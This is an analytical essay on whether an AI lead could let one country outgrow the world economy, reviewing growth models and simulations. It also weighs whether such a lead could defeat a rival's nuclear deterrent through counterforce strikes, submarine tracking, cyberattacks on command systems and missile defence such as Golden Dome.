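In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson gives the example of an American economy eight times as large as Britain's. After both have doubled, the American economy is still eight times as large.

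Under superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so a country further along the path grows faster than one behind it. Davidson expects AGI to cause such growth. A country could turn its output into chips and robots, which would serve as additional workers and produce more output. That loop alone would give fast growth at a constant percentage rate, since twice as many chips and robots would make about twice as much. The rate would rise if the larger economy also improved its technology faster, for example by running more AI researchers.

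Davidson (2021) pointed out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in world output sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, although output per head in the leading countries has grown steadily for the past 150. Growth may have sped up because, for most of that time, extra output supported a larger population, which supplied more workers and more ideas. This feedback stopped when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Robots and AI could restore it, and Davidson asked whether they would push growth above 30 percent a year, his threshold for explosive growth.

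A simple equation for growth of this kind is:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* is the strength of the feedback. In this model an economy's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table compares a leader that starts at 1.2 with a follower that starts at 1.0, both with *k* set at 0.05. At first the leader grows at 6 percent a year and the follower at 5 percent.

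| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The follower is always about three years and four months behind. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises because the leader grows by a larger and larger factor over that length of time. The equation gives the leader infinite output after 16 years and eight months, so it must stop being accurate well before then, as land, energy or new ideas run short.

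Davidson gives an example with a longer delay. If one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow at 3 percent a year, the smaller is about 14 years behind. If both later reach a point where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader's economy would then be 128 times as large as the follower's.

In this equation, the larger economy wins whether or not it has the better AI. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25 percent of world output and China about 20 percent, close to the ratio in the table. But China manufactures more, so if growth after AGI depends mostly on factories, the equation favours China.

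### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade share many of the benefits of each other's growth, so Davidson treats a group of trading countries as one economy. If the United States, with 25 percent of world output, stopped trading with the rest of the world, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or group therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

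Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the United States' output grew by a similar factor relative to that of other countries, its share would reach about 72 percent, and the same growth would give China two thirds. This is weak evidence, because Britain's rise took four centuries and its share reached only 8 percent.

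A coalition could pass one half sooner. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5 percent, so the coalition would lose its majority if even Australia left. But a smaller coalition might be enough if the excluded countries did not stay united.

No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson imagines that the United States has more than half of world output after AGI, then suddenly stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have more than half of world output. If its economy doubled every year, it would regain its old output in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

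This example assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose instead that the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the other countries keep trading with each other and lose only half of theirs. Each side would then have 20 percent of the original world output, and the leader would no longer have a majority. A leader that relied on foreign chipmaking machines could easily lose the larger share.

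### Copying

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy most persuasive. A leader has to discover each new technology, while a follower can often buy a product and take it apart, or learn from what the leader publishes, even if that is only an announcement. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Davidson thinks that graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

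Some models of AI competition explicitly include copying. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. If copying could also keep a follower's whole economy only six months behind, then at the end of Davidson's 14-year example, with output doubling every two years, the leader's economy would be 19 percent larger than the follower's instead of 128 times as large. Copying a design does not supply the factory to make it, so copying would narrow the gap by less than this, but even slow copying could prevent most of the divergence.

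The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. AI is more valuable when it has workers, factories and raw materials to direct, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson expects American AI to tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots there, even if an American company took much of the profit.

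A company that sells its technology abroad earns money from the sale but doesn't bear the cost to its country when foreigners learn to make the product themselves. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would therefore have to ban many sales that would make its own people richer. Davidson notes that shutting out other democracies to gain dominance would also conflict with many Americans' values.

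He concludes that a country or coalition with more than half of world output could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop copying. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their controls on AI chips. Another route is for a small group to seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. He is unsure how hard blocking copying would be. American export controls have not kept Chinese models more than a few months behind, so a leader would probably need much stricter measures, such as keeping its best systems private.

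Davidson also considers whether people might refuse to join a coalition for fear that some of its members would later outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the other 25. He replies that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. This reply is more convincing for a country than for a coalition, because in a coalition with barely half of world output, almost any large member could threaten to leave unless the others gave it a bigger share of the gains.

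Even a very large lead might be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and other countries could catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of those resources would make its lead permanent. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim more than 60 percent of the resources.

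He applies the same reasoning to a single company. Suppose it owns $1 trillion of factories and robots and expects rivals to match its AI in nine months. It would have to double its factories and robots every month to own more by then than the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion of physical capital. With Davidson's doubling time of one year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the company's chances were better than this, because its AI might improve enormously before rivals caught up.

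### When gaps widen in the RAND model

In Sytsma's model, copying and feedback have opposing effects on the leader's advantage, and either can be stronger. He measures each advantage as the logarithm of the ratio between the two countries, so a gap of zero means equality and each additional 0.7 roughly doubles the ratio. The technology gap, *X*, compares how good the two countries' AI is, and the deployment gap, *Z*, compares how much work AI does in each economy. The hardware gap, *H*, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them, and the capital gap, *K*, covers all other machines and buildings. Sytsma gives capital its usual weight of 30 percent in producing income, so the income gap is 0.3*K* + 0.7(*X* + *Z*).

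When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, technology and deployment change each year as follows:

change in *X* = *pX* + *βZ*

change in *Z* = *ρX* + *qZ*

The most important number is *p*, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, *p* is negative, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, *p* is positive. *β* measures how much a country improves its AI by using it widely, and *ρ* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. Sytsma always makes *q*, the effect of the gap in AI use on its own growth, negative because followers adopt AI too and leaders run out of new uses for it.

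The gaps close only if *p* + *q* is below zero and *pq* is greater than *βρ*. Suppose both gaps equal 1 and *p* and *q* are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by 0.2 in a year on its own. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.1, each gap adds 0.1 to the other, and both still shrink. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.3 instead, both gaps grow, even though AI does not speed up its own development.

Sytsma calls this second case a development flywheel. Luong argues that Chinese factories and robots will generate data for better models, which is the same loop with China as the country that gains. In a summary of his study, Sytsma also notes that China could gain an advantage without the best models because it can deploy AI and build infrastructure on a large scale.

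Hardware changes the result because the available chips and electricity limit how much work AI can do. A shortage at first holds the leader back. But the leader also has more income to spend on chips and power, and if it builds them faster than the follower can, the shortage increasingly holds back the follower instead and can protect the leader.

If copying is closing the technology gap, the hardware loop still widens the leader's advantage when:

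*βμ* > *p*(*r* + *μ*)

Here *μ* is how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware, and *r*, which is negative, is the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself. Sytsma lets *μ* range from 0.003 to 0.1, which he matches to annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of national output. Spending at the top of that range would be a mobilization on the scale of a major war.

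The level of spending can determine whether the gaps widen or close. If *p* is −0.15, *r* is −0.2 and *μ* is 0.1, the gaps widen as long as *β* is above 0.15, which is fairly low in Sytsma's range of zero to one. If *μ* is instead 0.02, they close even when *β* is 1. The four largest American technology companies planned to spend about 2 percent of American output on investment in 2026, so on these assumptions the leader would have to spend much more before hardware alone gave it a lasting advantage.

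Slow investment in ordinary machines and buildings delays part of the leader's income gain. Suppose that better and more widely used AI makes the leader's workforce, human and artificial, twice as productive as the follower's. The leader's income is then about 1.6 times the follower's before capital adjusts, and twice the follower's once it has. If equipment wears out at 10 percent a year, half of that increase takes about ten years.

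This delay does not affect whether the technology and deployment gaps widen when hardware is plentiful, so Sytsma concludes that slow capital can postpone divergence but not prevent it. However, he assumes that nothing else changes during the delay. A real follower could use the extra years to copy, invest or find allies, and any of these could change the parameters that determine the outcome.

### The simulations

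Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and let capital adjust quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

The gaps closed in about 20 percent of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. The table gives the share of runs that reached this hundredfold gap.

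| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. The feedback determined whether a lead grew, and the head start mainly affected how much it had grown by year 20.

Sytsma counts every run in which the gaps don't close as a decisive economic advantage, but many of these advantages were small. In the diverging runs that did not reach a hundredfold gap, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. A government might not notice that such a lead was widening.

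Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning that *p* was positive. Another 80 runs reached that gap through investment in hardware. Only 2 reached it through the development flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually ran into a shortage of hardware. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

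### How far the assumptions decide the result

Sytsma drew *p* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and in his equations a positive *p* always makes the gaps widen. His choice of range therefore guaranteed that 62.5 percent of the runs would diverge. He does not report this, but it follows from his published ranges. The shares depend on the assumption that every value in the range is equally likely, and there is no evidence for that.

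His counts also allow a rough estimate of how likely a hundredfold gap is under other beliefs about *p*. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive *p*, and 1,942 of those, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative *p*, 82 did, or about 5 percent. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of self-reinforcing AI progress, and accepted everything else in the model, should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time. Someone who put the chance at 90 percent should expect one about 70 percent of the time.

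The size of *p* matters as well as its sign. If *p* were 0.1 and there were no other feedback, a 10 percent lead in technology would grow to a twofold lead in 20 years. If *p* were 0.5, the same lead would grow to about 180-fold in eight years.

The upper limit of 0.5 for *p* is not well founded. Sytsma started from estimates that automating AI research would make software improve three to six times as fast, and used four. He then assumed that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying, which gave him an estimate of how much faster the leader's technology would improve each year. But in his equations *p* multiplies the existing gap, so a value of 0.5 matches the estimate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, the leader pulls away faster than the estimate supports.

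Copying might also become easier as the gap grows, because a follower far behind has more to gain from it. Sytsma acknowledges that this would make some leads stop growing at a large but finite size. It would also let more small leads close.

Recent measurements show no sign of a strongly positive *p*. The best downloadable models, which are mostly Chinese, are hardly further behind the best closed models than they were in 2025. But the feedback may not become strong until AI can do nearly all the research, and it might appear first in unreleased models.

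### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested two sets of policies that a follower might use to prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader's income had reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's AI research and makes it harder for the leader to obtain and build hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, so the leader earns and learns less from its use. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

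| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs. When strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by about 1.3 years if AI progress reinforced itself and by about 7 years if it did not.

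The poor results against self-reinforcing progress follow partly from the model's assumptions. Strong denial lowers *p* by only 0.06, and *p* in those runs could be as high as 0.5, so AI progress would still have reinforced itself in most of them. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research would do much better in the model, but Sytsma did not test one. It is hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such a policy without force.

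Sytsma mainly advises acting early, since weak action against a small gap can do more than strong action against a large one. When the leader's progress was self-reinforcing, strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if the follower acted early, twice as often as when it waited for a fivefold gap. Acting early matters less when the advantage comes from accumulating hardware, because strong denial at a fivefold gap still succeeded 93 percent of the time.

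He also treats these policies as free and always possible. Denial would work only if the follower controlled something that the leader needed and could not soon replace, such as a mineral or a type of machine. The follower would be more likely to have such control early on, before the leader could afford to build its own supply, which is another reason to act early. The model has two blocs and no allies, and it measures the gap between them by income, which is only one part of military power.

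### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

Many economists doubt that AI will make growth explosive, mainly because output depends on many kinds of work at once, and a shortage of one can hold back the rest. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but productivity is still limited by the work left to people, such as deciding which matrix to invert.

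Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining human tasks "weak links". They estimate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the others stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is those tasks' current share of the economy's costs, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3, which makes substitution hard. Software is about 2 percent of American output, so making it free and unlimited would raise total output by less than 1 percent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

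If they are right, a country that had automated all its office and research work would at first produce less than 20 percent more than a similar country that had automated none. A few months' lead in AI models would then give the leader very little advantage until it also automated physical work or built more factories. But the estimate is very sensitive to *σ*. If *σ* were 0.5, automating all cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent, and if it were 0.75, output would more than triple.

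Over time, better machines also produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulated this loop under two sets of assumptions. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across American business, economic growth rises to only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, nears 10 percent by 2040, and becomes explosive shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even at 10 percent growth, a six-month lead would mean only about 5 percent more output.

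Whether growth eventually explodes in their model depends roughly on whether this number is above 1:

(0.5 + 1.43*x*) / 3

In this formula, *x* is the percentage by which the share of tasks done by people shrinks each year. Jones and Tonetti use 1.7 percent for business generally, which gives just under 1, and 4 percent for the computer industry, which gives about 2. Even at 4 percent, the explosion takes about 40 years, because the last tasks done by people slow everything else until machines can do them.

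These simulations rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Their data end in 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work. If AI and robots take over human tasks much faster than computers did, neither set of assumptions will describe what happens.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much faster growth. Their model also assumes that new ideas become harder to find, but two feedback loops counteract this. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation that fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads through the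 remaining tasks fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything, so the disagreement is about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

Sytsma avoids this problem in his main model by assuming that AI can replace people in all work. He also considers a version in which AI replaces people imperfectly, and finds that the difference fades as AI comes to do most of the work. But his formula gives that result only if enough AI could make up for any shortage of human labour. If it could not, more AI would add less and less, and a large lead in deployment might produce only a small lead in income.

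*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), suggests that doubts about explosive growth are widespread. The typical respondent in every group, including economists and AI company employees, expected the American economy to grow about 2.5 percent a year. Even when asked to assume that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks and cost no more than they do, economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. If one country grew at that rate and another at 2.5 percent, the first country's economy would grow only about 21 percent relative to the second's over 20 years.

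Economists in the survey saw, on average, a 61 percent chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030, which would include robots that wash dishes as fast as people. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. They cite a review in which Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour.

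Economists rely heavily on the record of earlier technologies, so their forecasts are better evidence about the years when people still do many essential tasks than about later years. The period when a lead of a few months could decide a contest may come while people still do those tasks.

National output may also be the wrong measure of what a leader could gain. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work, such as caring for a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten, might need people for a long time. A shortage of people to do this work would slow the growth of national output, but a country does not need more carers or kindergartens to build another robot factory. Its production of machines and weapons could therefore grow much faster than its economy as a whole. This would require AI to take over the physical work in mines, power stations and factories, including the repairs and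 wiring that Jones and Tonetti also expect to be hard to automate.

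## Whether a lead could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent

A leader with far more factories and weapons than its rival would still have to fear the rival's nuclear missiles. As long as the rival has second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, the leader risks losing its own largest cities if it tries to dominate the rival.

### Why a bigger economy is not enough

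Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear states depend less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, but the United States has little power over Russia on matters Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and can't coerce it on such matters either. The hundredfold income gap in many of Sytsma's simulations would therefore not be enough by itself to dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

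Economic growth does not protect a country's cities from nuclear attack. If a leader's output grows tenfold while its rival's stays the same, the rival's missiles can still reach as many cities as before. But a threat of nuclear war is much less believable in a dispute over export markets than when a country's territory or government is at stake, so a richer country could still win many lesser disputes.

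In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner writes that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also thinks a lead of months could be decisive, so the leader would have to get these defences working before its rival could respond.

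Lalwani describes three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, stop its leaders from ordering a launch, or shoot down the missiles. A country with a lead in AI would probably combine them. If a rival has 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroys 90 percent of them, missile defence has to stop the remaining 100.

### Silos and mobile launchers

A counterforce strike targets a rival's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that such strikes were becoming much more effective. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. By 2017 better navigation and guidance had raised this to about 90 percent. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker needed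 49 warheads to be 99 percent sure of destroying a silo in 1985 and two in 2017.

The rival's easiest response is to launch its missiles before the attacking warheads land. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia or China. But Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that one fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He thinks leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the warning and order a launch. A frightened government could let officers launch on their own authority, which would save time but make an accidental war more likely.

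Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably collect far more data on these trucks than analysts can examine, so AI could help a great deal in finding them. Winter-Levy thinks AI might make the area an attacker has to search and bomb orders of magnitude smaller. The attacker would also need many radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night. According to Pimpale, the United States will launch the first satellite of such a network in 2028.

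Suppose a missile truck can drive in any direction at 30 miles an hour, and the attacker's warhead lands 20 minutes after the attacker last saw the truck. The truck could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square miles. If better software cuts the delay to 10 minutes, the area falls to 79 square miles. But if the truck also drives twice as fast, the area is 314 square miles again.

Other countermeasures are just as simple. The rival can hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks and move the real ones at night, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. AI can also help with deception. The RAND researcher Edward Geist expects it to be a "fog of war machine" that makes information about the enemy less reliable, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

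These measures work only if the rival uses them in time. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, where a surprise attack could destroy them without any search. Keeping some on the move would largely solve this problem, but it would cause more wear and more accidents.

Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep their forces safe from disarming strikes, while weaker countries with small arsenals struggle to do so. A leader in AI might therefore be able to disarm North Korea long before it could disarm Russia or China.

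### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack on a rival's nuclear forces could fail if it missed just one submarine.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that people would miss, such as weak sounds, small changes in the Earth's magnetic field and wakes on the surface. Pimpale expects radar satellites to detect some wakes and laser satellites to find submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, but thinks only underwater drones could follow them continuously.

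The number of drones an attacker would need depends heavily on how far away each can detect a submarine. If the attacker had to watch 10 million square miles of ocean and each drone had a range of 10 miles, it would need about 32,000 drones in position at all times. Software that doubled the range would cut this to about 8,000. If the rival made its submarines quiet enough to halve the range, the attacker would need about 127,000. Current drones also have to return often for power, so the total fleet would be larger.

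An attacker could use far fewer drones by following each submarine from port, since most countries keep only a few submarines at sea in peacetime. Lieber and Press report that at times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. He doesn't think the United States could ever have destroyed all Soviet nuclear forces in one strike.

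Russia and China now generally keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can protect them with their own sensors. They could also jam an attacker's signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. That forecast would be less dependable if AI greatly accelerated research on undersea sensing.

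A navy can practise tracking a rival's submarines in peacetime, which would give it some idea of how well its system worked, but it could not practise destroying all of them within a few minutes.

### Command systems

A software lead could matter soonest in an attack on the rival's command systems, because this needs the least new hardware. A commentary from LawAI describes a scenario in which a country with AGI sets the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to work against its rivals' cyber defences. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, though he is very unsure how well it would work.

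The American system for detecting attacks and sending launch orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. A country can also disconnect its most important computers from outside networks. This is one reason IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even superintelligence would probably struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. The paper also considers an attack in which tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions, but concludes that dozens of warheads might still survive.

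Pimpale doubts that anyone could completely hack a rival's warning system, but thinks AI could find flaws that an attacker could exploit to delay a decision or make leaders distrust the warning. A few minutes' delay could help the attacker a lot if warheads were only ten minutes away.

A rival can give orders in advance to retaliate if an attack kills its leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. These arrangements cost far less than the attack they are meant to defeat.

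An attacker also couldn't safely test its malware on the rival's real network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to build a model of the network from whatever its spies had learned. AI could run millions of simulated attacks on that model, but a mistake in the model would affect them all.

### Shooting down the surviving missiles

Suppose 100 warheads survive the first strike, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying the warhead it is aimed at. On average, 10 warheads get through if the defender fires one interceptor at each, and 1 gets through if it fires two that succeed or fail independently.

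| Shots at each warhead | Interceptors needed | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 4 | 400 | 0.01 | 99% |

Even with two shots at each warhead, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. The defence could get the same result with about 110 interceptors instead of 200 if it had time to see which warheads the first shots had missed. Faster software would help it spot the misses sooner, but the warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, which limits the time for a second shot.

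Decoys greatly increase the number of interceptors needed. If each of 100 warheads travels with nine decoys that look the same to the defence, there are 1,000 targets, and two shots at each take 2,000 interceptors. If software could recognise 90 percent of the decoys, only 190 targets would remain and 380 interceptors would be enough. But if it also mistook 5 percent of the warheads for decoys, the defence would not fire at five of them.

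The rival can also add warheads. If 200 survive, firing two interceptors at each takes 400 interceptors and lets an average of two warheads through. Keeping the average at one would take about 510 interceptors. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) reported that China was on track to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years. The Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave 70 of 700 warheads, or 150 of 1,500.

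The example's weakest assumption may be that shots are independent. If the rival has a decoy that fools every interceptor, a second shot fails for the same reason as the first. With even a 10 percent chance of such a shared flaw, the average number of warheads that get through two shots rises from 1 to about 11. The defender's tests can't rule out this flaw, because the rival will hide its best decoys and may use its own missile tests to mislead observers.

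Present defences fall far short of the 90 percent in the example. Pimpale puts the American stock at 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. These would destroy about 24 of 100 warheads without decoys. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, report that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades. The country has never shown that it can intercept even one long-range missile in the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

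### What Golden Dome would cost

The United States plans to build a national missile shield called Golden Dome. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities President Trump had ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit would make up about 60 percent of that total.

According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO's design has 7,800 satellites but could attack only 10 missiles launched at about the same time, with two shots at each. The satellites have to hit a missile in its first three to five minutes of flight, and because they orbit the Earth, only about 20 would be close enough to any launch site at any moment. Each satellite costs $22 million and lasts about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 in total.

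Hitting a missile this early can destroy all its warheads before it releases them. In an example from Lamb and Grego, a Russian submarine launches 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads in total. At the CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, stopping all 16 would take about 12,500 satellites. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report that estimates 1,600 or more satellites for each modern solid-fuel missile, which would mean at least 25,600 for the submarine.

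Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles. He imagines a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors, which would cost $2.2 trillion at the CBO's price but $220 billion if AI cut costs tenfold. A superpower could afford the lower price. At the CBO's ratio of interceptors to missiles, the constellation could attack about 128 missiles at once, which might be enough to stop a rival's retaliation after a fairly successful first strike.

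Automating office and engineering work probably would not cut costs tenfold. Pimpale argues that it could, citing the accounts of two rocket companies that spend roughly half to two thirds of their money on research and administration. But even if AI made all of that work free, costs would fall only by a factor of two to three, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production. He replies that many parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering behind them. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

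Even a tenfold cut in the cost of satellites might not make defence cheaper than attack. At the CBO's price, the leader would need about $17 billion of extra satellites for each additional missile that a rival could launch from the same area at the same time. After the cut, it would still need $1.7 billion of satellites per missile, many times the cost of the missile itself. The comparison favours the rival less if the leader can destroy most new missiles on the ground.

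The Pentagon disputes the CBO's estimate and expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, complained that the CBO had not consulted his office. But Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings. The two figures may describe different systems. Guetlein said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would focus on defending against small attacks by countries such as North Korea and surprise strikes on American leaders.

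### What a software lead could speed up

Golden Dome's schedule suggests that the parts relying on newer technology are slow to build. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), Trump said in May 2025 that the system would be finished in three years. By September 2026, its second stage, which relies on newer technology, was due in 2035. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests mostly checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. A country with better AI could probably do that work much faster.

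The hardware is harder to speed up. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that motor problems delayed America's next ground-based interceptor by 18 months. AI might have found a fault in the design sooner, but engineers would still have had to build and test-fire a new motor. Companies developing the orbiting interceptors had passed ground tests by August 2026 and will begin flight tests in 2027. After that, they would need factories able to make about 1,600 satellites a year just to replace those that wear out.

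A shortage of money could also delay the project. Guetlein warned in August that the effort would probably end without the extra funds Trump wanted for 2027, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In September, the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve those funds. Better AI would solve this problem only if it made the system much cheaper.

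Pimpale accepts that even with unlimited AI, a country would eventually have to wait for experiments. He estimates that it would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike once it had a large enough lead in AI. A rival that stayed about three months behind, as China is now, would soon have the same tools for designing decoys, quieter submarines and new missiles, and would have years to use them. The lead would therefore have to grow much larger to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent. Pimpale thinks this could happen if AI speeds up its own development and countries guard their research more closely.

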